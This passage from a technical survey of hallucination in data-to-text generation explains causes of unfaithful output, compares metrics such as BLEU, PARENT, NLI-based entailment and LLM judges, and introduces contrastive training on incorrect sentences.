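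| Three-branch decoder | 1.43% | 41.56 | 76.6% |

The standard model hallucinated far less than its references. This fits the gradient formula, because a particular birthday has a tiny $q(w)$ and is rarely the most probable continuation. The hierarchical model had the highest BLEU score and the highest hallucination rate of any model, presumably because it imitated the references most closely.

Deleting the flagged words from the references produced the most factual sentences but often cut them short. For the art historian Wayne Dynes, the model wrote only that he "is a professor". The three-branch decoder included more of the table's information and kept its BLEU score. Its measured hallucination rate of 1.43% is probably too low, because Rebuffel and colleagues measured it with the same labels they had used to train the model. Human judges found unsupported content in nearly a quarter of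 its sentences.

A second test used the original Wikipedia sentences from ToTTo, before annotators had cleaned them. Judges rated 79.4% of these references as entirely factual, compared with 55.9% of the three-branch decoder's outputs and 20.6% of the standard model's. The standard model was much less faithful than the text it had learned from, so imitating unsupported additions in the references can't by itself explain most of its errors.

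### Misreading the input and going wrong while writing

Ji and colleagues also note that models hallucinate even when a dataset has very little divergence. They attribute the remaining errors to how a model reads its input and how it generates text.

**Exposure bias** is the mismatch between training a model only to continue reference texts and then using it to continue its own output. The model gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. If a summary wrongly begins "21 y.o.", the model has to continue a sentence about a young adult with pneumonia, and the words that best fit that opening may not fit the record.

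One of Shi and colleagues' examples looks like such a failure. The only fact in the input was that the US Naval Academy is in Annapolis. The model wrote that the academy was renamed during World War II, gave the same name as both the old and the new one, and then repeated the whole claim.

If errors build on each other, longer texts should be disproportionately worse. According to Priyanka and colleagues, one LLM judge found faithfulness errors in 8% of T5-large's outputs for graphs with one or two triples and in 26% for graphs with four or more. But a larger graph also offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the two groups average 1.5 and 5 triples, and each triple carries the same independent risk. The expected error rate for the larger graphs is then

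$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{5/1.5} \approx 0.24$$

That is close to the observed 26%, so exposure bias may add little here. For T5-Gemma2, a newer encoder-decoder, the rate rose from 9% to 38%, above the 27% given by the same calculation. Compounding errors could explain that excess, but so could the greater difficulty of distinguishing many entities.

**Random sampling.** Some decoding methods draw the next token at random from the most probable ones instead of always taking the top one, as greedy decoding does. Ji and colleagues cite work on dialogue in which such sampling was associated with more hallucination. The earlier example with invented probabilities shows why. If "antibiotics" has a probability of 0.55 and "amoxicillin" 0.30, greedy decoding always writes "antibiotics", while sampling from the full distribution writes "amoxicillin" 30% of the time. Sampling can't be the whole explanation,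 because models also hallucinate under greedy decoding.

**Similar entities.** When a decoder predicts a token, a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes. Ji and colleagues describe how attention to the wrong part can make the decoder mix up facts about two similar entities. Suppose the patient table had a second row for a woman of 67 with asthma who uses an inhaler. Both treatments would follow the same header, and only their position would link each to a patient. A summary that gave the inhaler to the man with pneumonia would be wrong even though all its words came from the table.

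Kochelka and colleagues counted errors of this general kind in texts generated from triples by prompted models. According to an LLM judge, models with more than 100 billion parameters used a wrong entity in under 1% of outputs, and the smallest models did so in 2% to 5%. These counts do not show that attention causes the errors. A better test would vary only the number of similar rows.

A relation's label doesn't always make its direction clear. In the triple (X, hasToItsNorth, Y), Y is the place to the north, and a model that reads the label the other way will reverse the fact. Models can also give a relation more meaning than it has. Priyanka and colleagues found generated text with "official language" where the relation was "language", and "county seat" where it was "largest city".

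Descriptions of database queries have a similar problem with operators. The condition "age > 45" excludes a patient who is exactly 45, while "age >= 45" includes him. A model that writes "over 45" for both describes one of them wrongly. The cross-entropy loss penalizes this only as a few wrong tokens, as it would a clumsy preposition. This may partly explain why the plain neural model in the CoSQL experiments preserved the logic of only 27% of queries, though the judges didn't count operator errors separately.

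### Interference from what the model already knows

A pretrained model stores many facts in its parameters. Ji and colleagues cite research in which large pretrained models prioritized these facts over the input. In data-to-text generation, that could lead a model to replace a value in the data with one it has learned, or to add a learned detail that isn't in the data.

The memory-conflict hypothesis is about replacement. It predicts that a model will be less faithful when the input contradicts what it learned in pretraining. Kochelka and colleagues tested this in 2026 with facts about Czech and Slovak topics. They used an LLM to turn questions and answers from an existing benchmark into triples, and made three kinds of input:

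- 1,023 factual inputs, with the original triples
- 912 counterfactual inputs, in which they replaced entities at random with real ones of the same type, such as one date with another
- 912 fictional inputs, with invented entities

Nine models with openly available weights turned all 2,847 inputs into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt told them to use only the triples and to preserve every number and date. Since this produced more than 100,000 texts, LLM judges rated their faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the mean scores from the main judge, Kimi K3, for inputs that existed in all three versions:

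| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual input lowered scores by only 0.049 points on average. The drop was smallest for the large models, even though they were better at telling true triples from false ones and so should have had more conflicts between input and memory. Language had a much larger effect, with a mean score across all models of 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian. This gap was largely because small models often failed to write in Upper Sorbian at all.

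With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the penalty for the same texts was 0.177. The judges' results differed even more for large models. DeepSeek found hallucinations in 3.2% of outputs when the large model that wrote them had classified the input as factual, and in 10.7% when it had classified the input as counterfactual. Kimi's figures were 0.6% and 0.7%. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the experiment would have seemed to support the hypothesis.

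To choose between the judges, Kochelka and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with their own on 540 texts and another 108 held-out texts. They had also used their ratings of the 540 texts to improve the judges' instructions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

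| Judge | Kappa, 540 texts | Kappa, 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kimi's agreement with the human ratings stayed high on the new texts, but DeepSeek's dropped. Claude Opus 5 had the highest agreement but cost too much to run on the full set.

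Kimi's scores, however, were 0.35 points above the human scores for factual inputs and 0.16 points above them for counterfactual inputs. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty, so Kimi's bias as a judge might explain the entire penalty.

An average can also hide errors that matter. Under the judge's instructions, a text with one wrong value and no other fault scores 4 instead of 5. A penalty of 0.049 could therefore mean one extra error in about 20 texts. For the large models, a penalty of 0.02 would mean one in 50, which a hospital might still find unacceptable.

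Some outputs do show stored knowledge overriding the data. Llama 4 Scout, which restored the year 1620 for the Battle of White Mountain, also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl hadn't been born yet. In another run, Kochelka and colleagues told the models to treat every triple as authoritative even if it seemed false. The average score changed by only 0.012 points, so the instruction did not generally prevent such errors.

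The choice of local facts limits what the experiment can show. Even the best model classified only 54% of the inputs correctly, and the small models did little better than chance (about 33%). A model that has never learned the true date cannot substitute it for a false one. Kochelka and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping inputs according to how each model had classified them. Large models scored 4.94 on triples they had labelled factual and 4.92 on those they had labelled counterfactual, so there was almost no penalty even in this comparison. Very famous facts could still produce stronger conflicts.

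### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones

Reference divergence mainly affects fine-tuned models, although noisy examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Even in fine-tuned models, it can't explain most of the errors on WebNLG, where the references are fairly clean.

Priyanka and colleagues compared two models on 110 WebNLG graphs, with one author marking errors and a second reviewing disputed cases. One was a fine-tuned T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the other was Nemotron-3-Ultra, a prompted model with 550 billion. The annotators found faithfulness errors in 14 of T5's outputs and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could easily be chance. The types of error differed much more:

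| Outputs with the error, out of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or reversed relation, or altered name or value | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| Missing triple | 11 | 1 |

Misread relations and corrupted names therefore seem to occur mostly in the output of small models. The comparison alone can't separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning. But Kochelka and colleagues prompted all nine of their models, and the small ones still reversed relations and confused entities more often than the large ones.

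Elaboration is the error that persists in large models. The memory-conflict results don't rule out stored knowledge as its source, because counterfactual inputs test whether a model replaces facts in the data. A model that writes "amoxicillin" where the record has "antibiotics" adds a detail without contradicting the record. A direct test would compare records in which a missing detail is easy to guess with records in which it isn't. It would also need human annotators, since the two LLM judges that Priyanka and colleagues used flagged only one of the twelve elaborations in their sample.

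## How faithfulness is measured

To calculate fact-level precision, someone has to split a text into statements and check each one against the data. This is impractical for developers who compare many versions of a model on thousands of inputs, so they rely mostly on automatic metrics. Each metric compares the output with a reference text, the data, or both. It is hard to tell errors from harmless rewording when comparing with a reference, and comparing with the data usually requires another model, which also makes mistakes.

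### BLEU and the cost of one wrong word

BLEU counts matching n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where BP is a penalty for outputs that are shorter than the reference, and equals 1 for all others. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, but a single sentence is enough to show the problem. Suppose the reference is "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given antibiotics", which has 12 words, and the output ends in "amoxicillin" instead. The wrong word comes last, so it spoils only one n-gram of each length:

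$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{11}{12} \cdot \tfrac{10}{11} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} \cdot \tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.904$$

That is 90.4 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Changing "male" to "man" instead would leave the sentence faithful but lower its score to 76.9, because the third word belongs to more n-grams than the last. The full rewording "A man of 45 with pneumonia and a persistent cough is receiving antibiotics" is faithful and covers the whole record, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

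This matters more as models become less tied to the style of one dataset. Priyanka and colleagues list outputs from GPT-5 mini that mean the same as the references but share few words with any of them.

Other reference-based metrics have similar problems. ROUGE and METEOR also match words. BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for each word, so it scores "man" and "male" as similar in meaning. But it also scores "amoxicillin" and "antibiotics" as similar, and it doesn't use the record, which would show why the difference matters.

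### PARENT: adding the table to the comparison

BLEU penalises a model for leaving out facts that are in the reference but not in the table. Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT to avoid this. It first estimates $w(g)$, the probability that an n-gram $g$ is correct given the table. In the simplest version, $w(g)$ is the share of the words in $g$ that appear anywhere in the table, including its headers.

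Let $G_n$ and $R_n$ be the n-grams of the output and the reference, and $\#_G(g)$ and $\#_R(g)$ the number of times each text contains $g$. Let $\#_{G,R}(g)$ be the smaller of the two counts. Precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_n} \left[\#_{G,R}(g) + \left(\#_G(g) - \#_{G,R}(g)\right) w(g)\right]}{\sum_{g \in G_n} \#_G(g)}$$

An n-gram gets full credit if it matches the reference, and otherwise gets $w(g)$. Recall has two parts, one for the reference and one for the table:

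$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_{G,R}(g)\, w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_R(g)\, w(g)} \qquad E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{LCS}(r_k, G)}{|r_k|}$$

The weight $w(g)$ means that a model loses little for omitting the reference's unsupported facts. In the table part, $r_k$ is one of the table's $K$ values, $|r_k|$ is its length in words, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of its words that appears in the same order in the output $G$, possibly with gaps. PARENT takes geometric means over n-grams of one to four words, giving $E_p$ and $E_r(R)$, and combines the two kinds of recall as

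$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda} \, E_r(T)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the table. The final score is the harmonic mean of $E_p$ and $E_r$.

One WikiBio reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but his infobox doesn't mention the band. An output that says he was in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that says he was a drummer from Seattle, Washington, as the infobox does, gets 0.73. PARENT scores the supported sentence higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.76 for the false one.

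PARENT is still not very sensitive to a single wrong word. With the antibiotics sentence as the reference, the amoxicillin sentence has a precision of 0.91. Its table recall falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but only because the word "antibiotics" is missing. If the output said "antibiotics, namely amoxicillin", table recall would stay at 0.9 despite the wrong word. Recall therefore can't measure hallucination, although Duong and colleagues report PARENT recall alone as a measure of faithfulness.

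Giving full credit for a match with the reference is also risky. Dhingra and colleagues assume that a system is unlikely to produce the same unsupported words as the reference. That is reasonable for "Silkworm", but not for additions that are common in the training data. If many references name amoxicillin, a model will learn to name it too, and PARENT's precision will count the word as correct whenever the reference contains it.

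To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 judgments in which crowd workers chose the better of two texts for a WikiBio table. They then correlated the resulting human scores with automatic ones, both for four different types of system and for 13 settings of a single model:

| Metric | Correlation, four systems | Correlation, 13 settings |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | -0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.70 | -0.08 |
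| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The negative figure means that someone choosing settings by ROUGE would tend to pick the worse ones. PARENT did much better, although the workers were judging naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness. BLEU was more useful on WebNLG, where the references are clean. Its correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.78, compared with 0.88 for the better version of PARENT.

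These correlations are for averages over many texts, so PARENT can help rank systems. It's a poor filter for single outputs, because it agreed with the workers only about 60% of the time when choosing the better of two texts, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for chance.

For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues changed the table part of recall to use only the highlighted cells.

### Checking entailment in both directions

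Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, dispense with references. They use an NLI model, which takes two texts and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Templates first turn each triple into a sentence, such as "The treatment of the patient is antibiotics." The method then runs two kinds of check:

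- **Omissions:** does the generated text entail each fact?
- **Hallucinations:** do all the facts together entail the generated text?

A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three results. With $F = \{f_1, \dots, f_m\}$ as the facts, $y$ as the text and $P(a \Rightarrow b)$ as the probability that $a$ entails $b$, the overall score is the lowest probability from any check:

$$s(y) = \min\Bigl(\min_i P(y \Rightarrow f_i),\; P(F \Rightarrow y)\Bigr)$$

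The table applies this to the patient record, with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Check | "…given antibiotics" | "…given amoxicillin" |
|---|---|---|
| Text entails age 45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Text entails male | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Text entails persistent cough | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Text entails pneumonia | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Text entails antibiotics | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Record entails text | 0.90 | 0.05 |
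| **Entailment score (minimum)** | **0.40** | **0.05** |
| **BLEU** | **100** | **90.4** |

The wrong drug lowers BLEU by less than 10 points but lowers the hallucination check from 0.90 to 0.05. A drawback of using the minimum is that the overall score doesn't show whether a text omits something or invents something. The antibiotics sentence, for example, gets only 0.40 because it leaves out "persistent". Dušek and Kasner recommend skipping the omission checks when a system is free to choose its content, unless the chosen facts are known.

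The score isn't the share of faithful texts either. In tests by Duong and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama 2 averaged 46 out of 100 on ToTTo. On the same dataset, human raters working with Nan and colleagues judged 81% of the sentences from a much smaller fine-tuned T5 faithful. The models differ, but the larger one is unlikely to have been unfaithful in more than half of its texts.

The method agreed with a handwritten checking script on 93% of E2E outputs and with human ratings on a little over 75% of WebNLG outputs. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged their metric correct in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. Its actual mistakes included rejecting "cheap" as a description of a restaurant with prices under £20, a match that requires knowing what counts as cheap.

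The metric was less accurate on texts with more varied wording. On expert-annotated E2E texts, it was right for 98% of one neural system's outputs but only 70% of human-written descriptions. Large language models vary their wording more than the systems of 2020 did, so the 98% figure may be too optimistic for them.

The labels for individual errors are less reliable than the overall result. In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is by the river, and the text adds that customers can bring their kids. This doesn't contradict the facts, but the NLI model gives a probability of 0.72 that it does. The metric correctly rejects the text, but anyone using it to separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations would wrongly count this one as intrinsic.

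### Classifiers trained to check tables

An ordinary NLI model has little practice in counting rows or subtracting numbers. For LogicNLG, Chen and colleagues therefore used TableBERT, a classifier trained on TabFact, a dataset of statements that are either true or false according to a Wikipedia table. Their metric, NLI-Acc, is the share of $N$ outputs that the classifier accepts:

$$\text{NLI-Acc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,p_{\text{NLI}}(y_i \mid T_i) > 0.5\,\bigr]$$

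Here $T_i$ is the table, $y_i$ is the output, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A companion metric, SP-Acc, translates each sentence into a small program, runs it on the table and counts how often the result is "true". For the sentence about Colombia's silver medals, the program would subtract Canada's total from Colombia's. Chen and colleagues report both metrics because SP-Acc is more sensitive to calculation errors and NLI-Acc is more sensitive to errors of meaning.

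Neither SP-Acc nor the TableBERT classifier is very accurate. *PLOG* (2022) reports that TableBERT classifies only 65.1% of TabFact statements correctly and accepts too many sentences as faithful. The programs SP-Acc uses are often irrelevant to the sentence. *PLOG* proposes using two stronger classifiers, TAPEX and TAPAS, which reach 84.2% and 81.0% on TabFact. However, *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (2023) reports that TAPAS also accepts too many sentences, and considers only TAPEX more reliable.

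The evaluation by Nan and colleagues shows how far NLI-Acc can be from human judgment. Three people rated 200 outputs of a fine-tuned T5 on each dataset:

| Dataset | NLI-Acc | Faithful according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | 74.8% | 61.3% |
| LogicNLG | 84.1% | 40.7% |
| ToTTo | 90.3% | 81.0% |

NLI-Acc is higher on LogicNLG than on FeTaQA, but the raters found far more errors on LogicNLG. The gap in factual errors is probably larger than the ratings show, because the raters also rejected FeTaQA answers that included unnecessary facts. Although NLI-Acc was designed for LogicNLG, it accepted about twice as many LogicNLG sentences as the raters did.

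### Matching entities and facts

A simpler check is to extract the names in an output and look for them in the table. Nan and colleagues use a named-entity recogniser, a model that finds the names of people, places and so on, and sort what it finds into four groups:

| In the reference | In the table | What this usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right entity |
| Yes | No | Unsupported content that the reference also has |
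| No | Yes | A wrong or unnecessary choice from the table |
| No | No | An invented entity |

A fifth measure is the share of the reference's entities that appear in the output. "Amoxicillin" belongs in the last row, but a standard recogniser might not treat a drug as a named entity.

The groups also mean different things on different datasets. On LogicNLG, 62% of the entities the fine-tuned T5 generated were in the table but not in the reference. This isn't a sign of error, because the reference is only one of many acceptable statements. A text can also contain only correct names and still be false, like the sentence that called Ikunum the son of Sargon.

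Extracting whole facts would catch such reversals. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the table from a text, and compared the rebuilt pairs, such as "occupation: drummer", with the original table. The model extracted facts poorly, with an F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 35%. The resulting metric still correlated with human scores at about 0.75 and 0.76 in the two WikiBio tests, perhaps because many extraction errors cancelled out in the averages.

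### BARTScore and FactCC on linearised data

Some metrics come from text summarisation, where the input is ordinary prose. To use them for data-to-text generation, researchers first linearise the table or graph. *BARTScore* (2021) scores a text by its log probability under BART, given another text. With equal weight for every token, the score for an output $y$ given the linearised data $x$ is

$$\text{BARTScore}(x \to y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\text{BART}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

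This is the same kind of next-token probability that a generator uses, so it also tends to favor plausible errors. Suppose BART gives "antibiotics" a probability of 0.55 and "amoxicillin" 0.30, as in the earlier example. If each of the 12 words is a single token, the wrong drug lowers the average log-probability by only $(\log 0.55 - \log 0.30)/12 \approx 0.05$. A less likely wrong drug would lower it more, although it would be no less faithful to the record.

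BARTScore also depends on the direction of the calculation. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a paper on correcting false claims, measures how probable the evidence is given the corrected claim. In data-to-text generation, that direction would measure how well a text covers the data, and an invented detail might hardly change the score. Papers that report BARTScore without stating the direction are therefore hard to compare.

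FactCC is a classifier that judges whether a summary is consistent with its source. It was trained on documents paired with summaries that contain artificial errors, and linearised triples are unlike those documents.

Hashem and colleagues used both BLEU and FactCC on House, where the references contain many unsupported claims. FactCC accepted only 48.5% of a sample of these references. An earlier graph-to-text model scored 3.6 on BLEU and 49.5 on FactCC, while the model that Hashem and colleagues proposed scored 2.5 and 63.6. The lower BLEU score is not necessarily a fault, since a model that imitated the style of these references would also make unsupported claims.

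### Testing the metrics with known errors

Nan and colleagues also tested metrics on texts with a known share of errors. They took the reference answers in FeTaQA's test set and made some of them unfaithful by replacing an entity with a wrong one, such as a different king from the same table. They then scored the altered references as if they were a system's outputs:

| Unfaithful answers | NLI-Acc | PARENT | BLEU | BERTScore |
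|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 25% | 73.3 | 87.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| 50% | 61.2 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 98.9 |
| 75% | 48.6 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 98.3 |
| 100% | 36.2 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 97.7 |

All four scores fall steadily, but BERTScore drops by only 2.3 points when every answer is wrong. BLEU drops by 15.6 points, to 84.4, but this larger drop is visible only because these texts otherwise match the references word for word. The fine-tuned T5 had a much lower BLEU score of 30.5 on the same test set, even though raters found most of its answers faithful.

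NLI-Acc responds most strongly, but it rejected about 14% of the original references and accepted 36% of the altered ones. If $f$ is the share of faithful texts, these rates imply

$$\text{NLI-Acc} \approx 86.2 f + 36.2 (1 - f)$$

For $f = 0.5$ this gives 61.2, which matches the table. By the same formula, T5's score of 74.8 on FeTaQA would mean that 77% of its answers were faithful, but the raters accepted 61%. Part of the gap comes from the raters' rule against unnecessary facts. The classifier may also miss more errors in model output than in the test, because the test contains wrong entities but no wrong relations, as Nan and colleagues acknowledge.

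### When BLEU and entailment move apart

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, by Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, describes an experiment from October 2026 in which BLEU and entailment led to opposite conclusions about the same model. A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and fills in the words over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The main model was LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters.

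For evaluation, the models described the highlighted cells of tables from 500 ToTTo examples. The prompt contained 0 to 10 demonstrations, each a similar table with its reference sentence. The entailment score was the mean probability that the linearised table entails the output, so it penalised hallucinations but not omissions. Merimi and colleagues also tested LLaDA after fine-tuning it with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

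| Demonstrations | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned: BLEU | Fine-tuned: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

With five demonstrations, LLaDA's BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, while its entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The highest BLEU score, 24.2, came with an entailment score of 0.36. With one demonstration, the fine-tuned model's entailment score was statistically significantly lower, but its BLEU score was not significantly higher when compared sentence by sentence.

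One of the failures suggests a cause. The input gave a year (2016), a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), and the reference named Alma Jodorowsky as the actor. Her name was missing from the input because Merimi and colleagues had kept only the highlighted cells. LLaDA named Maisie Williams instead, and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks. If the demonstrations also contain names that are missing from their tables, the model learns from them to say who played a role and to invent the name. Its output then resembles the reference more closely but has less support in the data.

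If this is right, part of the effect comes from leaving out the page titles, which often supply the missing name in ToTTo. Entailment might fall less with the full input. The experiment still illustrates how BLEU can improve because a model has learned to imitate unsupported content.

Three smaller models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the diffusion model MDLM, had BLEU scores below 8 in every setting. With three demonstrations, GPT-2 had an entailment score of 0.30, although annotators judged none of its outputs faithful. Its score of 0.52 without demonstrations, about the same as LLaDA's with five, therefore does not show that the two were equally faithful.

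That annotation covered only 30 outputs per model. The annotators judged 14 of LLaDA's outputs faithful (47%) and 8 of the fine-tuned version's (27%), a difference that could be due to chance. The other three categories were entity substitution, topic drift and other unsupported content. The percentages for the four categories add up to 120% for LLaDA and 64% for GPT-Neo. Overlap between categories could explain LLaDA's total but not GPT-Neo's.

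All the models are small by current standards, and the experiment ran on a single laptop graphics card. It doesn't show whether demonstrations have the same effect on the large models people now use.

### Human annotators and LLM judges

Span annotation means marking the exact words that are wrong and categorizing each error. This is more useful feedback than a single score because a developer can see, for example, that "amoxicillin" is the problem. Kasner and colleagues compared crowd workers with LLM judges on this task, using 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Of the 230 workers who took a qualification test, 50 passed.

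Measuring agreement is complicated because two annotators can mark overlapping but different words. Kasner and colleagues give partial credit for the overlap. If $A$ contains the judge's spans and $\hat{A}$ the human's, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{|a \cap \hat{a}|}{|a|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|\hat{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \hat{A}} \frac{|a \cap \hat{a}|}{|\hat{a}|}$$

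where $|a|$ is a span's length in characters and $a \cap \hat{a}$ is the overlap between matching spans. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the judge marks "amoxicillin" (11 characters) and the human marks "given amoxicillin" (17). Precision is 1, recall is 0.65 and $F_1$ is 0.79, even though they found the same error. If they choose different categories, the strict version of the score is 0.

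| Judge | $F_1$, same category | $F_1$, any category |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The first three judges mostly agreed with the crowd workers as well as the workers agreed with each other, though these figures look low. Even the researchers, who wrote the guidelines, averaged an $F_1$ of only 0.44 among themselves on 12 texts.

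Low agreement could mean that the LLM judges were wrong, that the crowd workers were wrong, or that each had found different real errors. To find out, Kasner and colleagues checked samples of the annotations without knowing which model had made them. For data-to-text outputs, they judged 52 of 108 LLM annotations and 49 of 108 crowd worker annotations fully correct. In the wider check, which included a propaganda task, the correct LLM annotations had only 24% strict overlap with human ones. Crowdsourced annotations are thus a weak standard for testing a metric unless experts check them or several people's annotations are combined.

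Annotating 1,000 outputs cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. The workers took 129 seconds per output, and o3-mini took 22.

The judges were sometimes too strict, marking rounded numbers as misleading and subjective phrases as factual errors despite instructions to accept both. In other cases they misread the data, for example claiming that wind speeds were missing when they were present. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step reduced its annotations from 2.4 to 0.8 per text, because its reasoning led it to dismiss real errors. Detailed guidelines helped, while solved examples improved one model's results and worsened another's.

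The judges in this comparison date from late 2024 and early 2025. Kochelka and colleagues used newer judges, and their results still depended on the choice of judge.

Judges can also answer simpler questions. For example, Priyanka and colleagues ask for a yes or no on whether the graph supports every fact in the text, along with an explanation. Duong and colleagues show GPT-4 two texts and ask which is more faithful to the data. Pairwise comparison is enough to compare two systems, but it doesn't show how often either one is wrong, since the more faithful text can still contain an error.

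A smaller model trained to check faithfulness can be cheaper than a general LLM. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check claims against documents and explain its decisions. The model outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over 12 tasks. The tasks use prose documents, so this result may not carry over to tables and graphs.

### When the metric and the model learn from the same errors

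Many methods for improving faithfulness train a model on artificial errors, such as swapped names. Many metrics are also trained or validated on artificial errors. If the two sets of errors are alike, the metric will exaggerate the improvement, because training removes the mistakes that the metric detects best.

Suppose 100 outputs include 20 with a wrong entity and another 20 with a wrong relation. A metric detects 90% of the wrong entities but only 10% of the wrong relations, so it reports $18 + 2 = 20$ errors. A new training method then halves the number of wrong entities but doesn't change the number of wrong relations. The true number of errors falls by 25%, from 40 to 30, while the reported number falls by 45%, from 20 to $9 + 2 = 11$.

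The test with altered FeTaQA answers has this problem because Nan and colleagues used swapped entities both to test the metrics and to train their own model. The test shows that NLI-Acc can detect swapped entities, but it doesn't show that a higher NLI-Acc after such training means fewer errors of other kinds.

A metric can also influence a model's training even if the metric was not trained on the same examples. Hashem and colleagues use BARTScore to label each training reference as having low, medium or high hallucination, ask the model for "low" when generating text, and then use BARTScore to evaluate the output. The model has therefore learned to produce text that BARTScore rates highly, which may not be faithful. Their FactCC scores are better evidence because FactCC was not used in training.

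Using a metric to choose settings has a similar but milder effect. Duong and colleagues used the entailment score to choose every method's settings, then reported that score on the test set. This treats the methods equally but favours settings that suit the quirks of one NLI model.

A second metric helps only if it misses different errors from the first. Two classifiers trained on swapped names could agree and both miss a reversed relation. A stronger check is to have people mark errors in a sample of real outputs, without knowing which system wrote them, and to compare the results separately for each type of error.

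## Training on incorrect sentences as well as correct ones

An entailment model can flag "amoxicillin" after a system has written it, but the cross-entropy loss used in training treats it like any other word that isn't in the reference. As a result, "antibiotics" and "amoxicillin" can both remain likely outputs for a new record.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, show this by rewriting the cross-entropy loss for a correct token $y$ in terms of the scores $\phi$:

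$$-\log P(y) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{w \neq y} \exp\bigl(\phi(w) - \phi(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The loss compares the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary, so "amoxicillin" is one term among tens of thousands.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect on multiple-choice science questions. One asks which substance is a compound, where the answer is table salt and a tempting wrong answer is salt water. When they fine-tuned a language model on correct answers only, those answers became more probable, but the most likely wrong answers lost little probability.

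Contrastive methods also train on incorrect text. A positive example is a text that the data support, usually the reference. A negative example is an unfaithful text for the same data, or a faithful text paired with the wrong data. Training pushes the model away from the negative examples. If the two sentences differ only in that the positive ends in "antibiotics" and the negative in "amoxicillin", the pair isolates the word that makes the negative unfaithful.

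### Three loss functions

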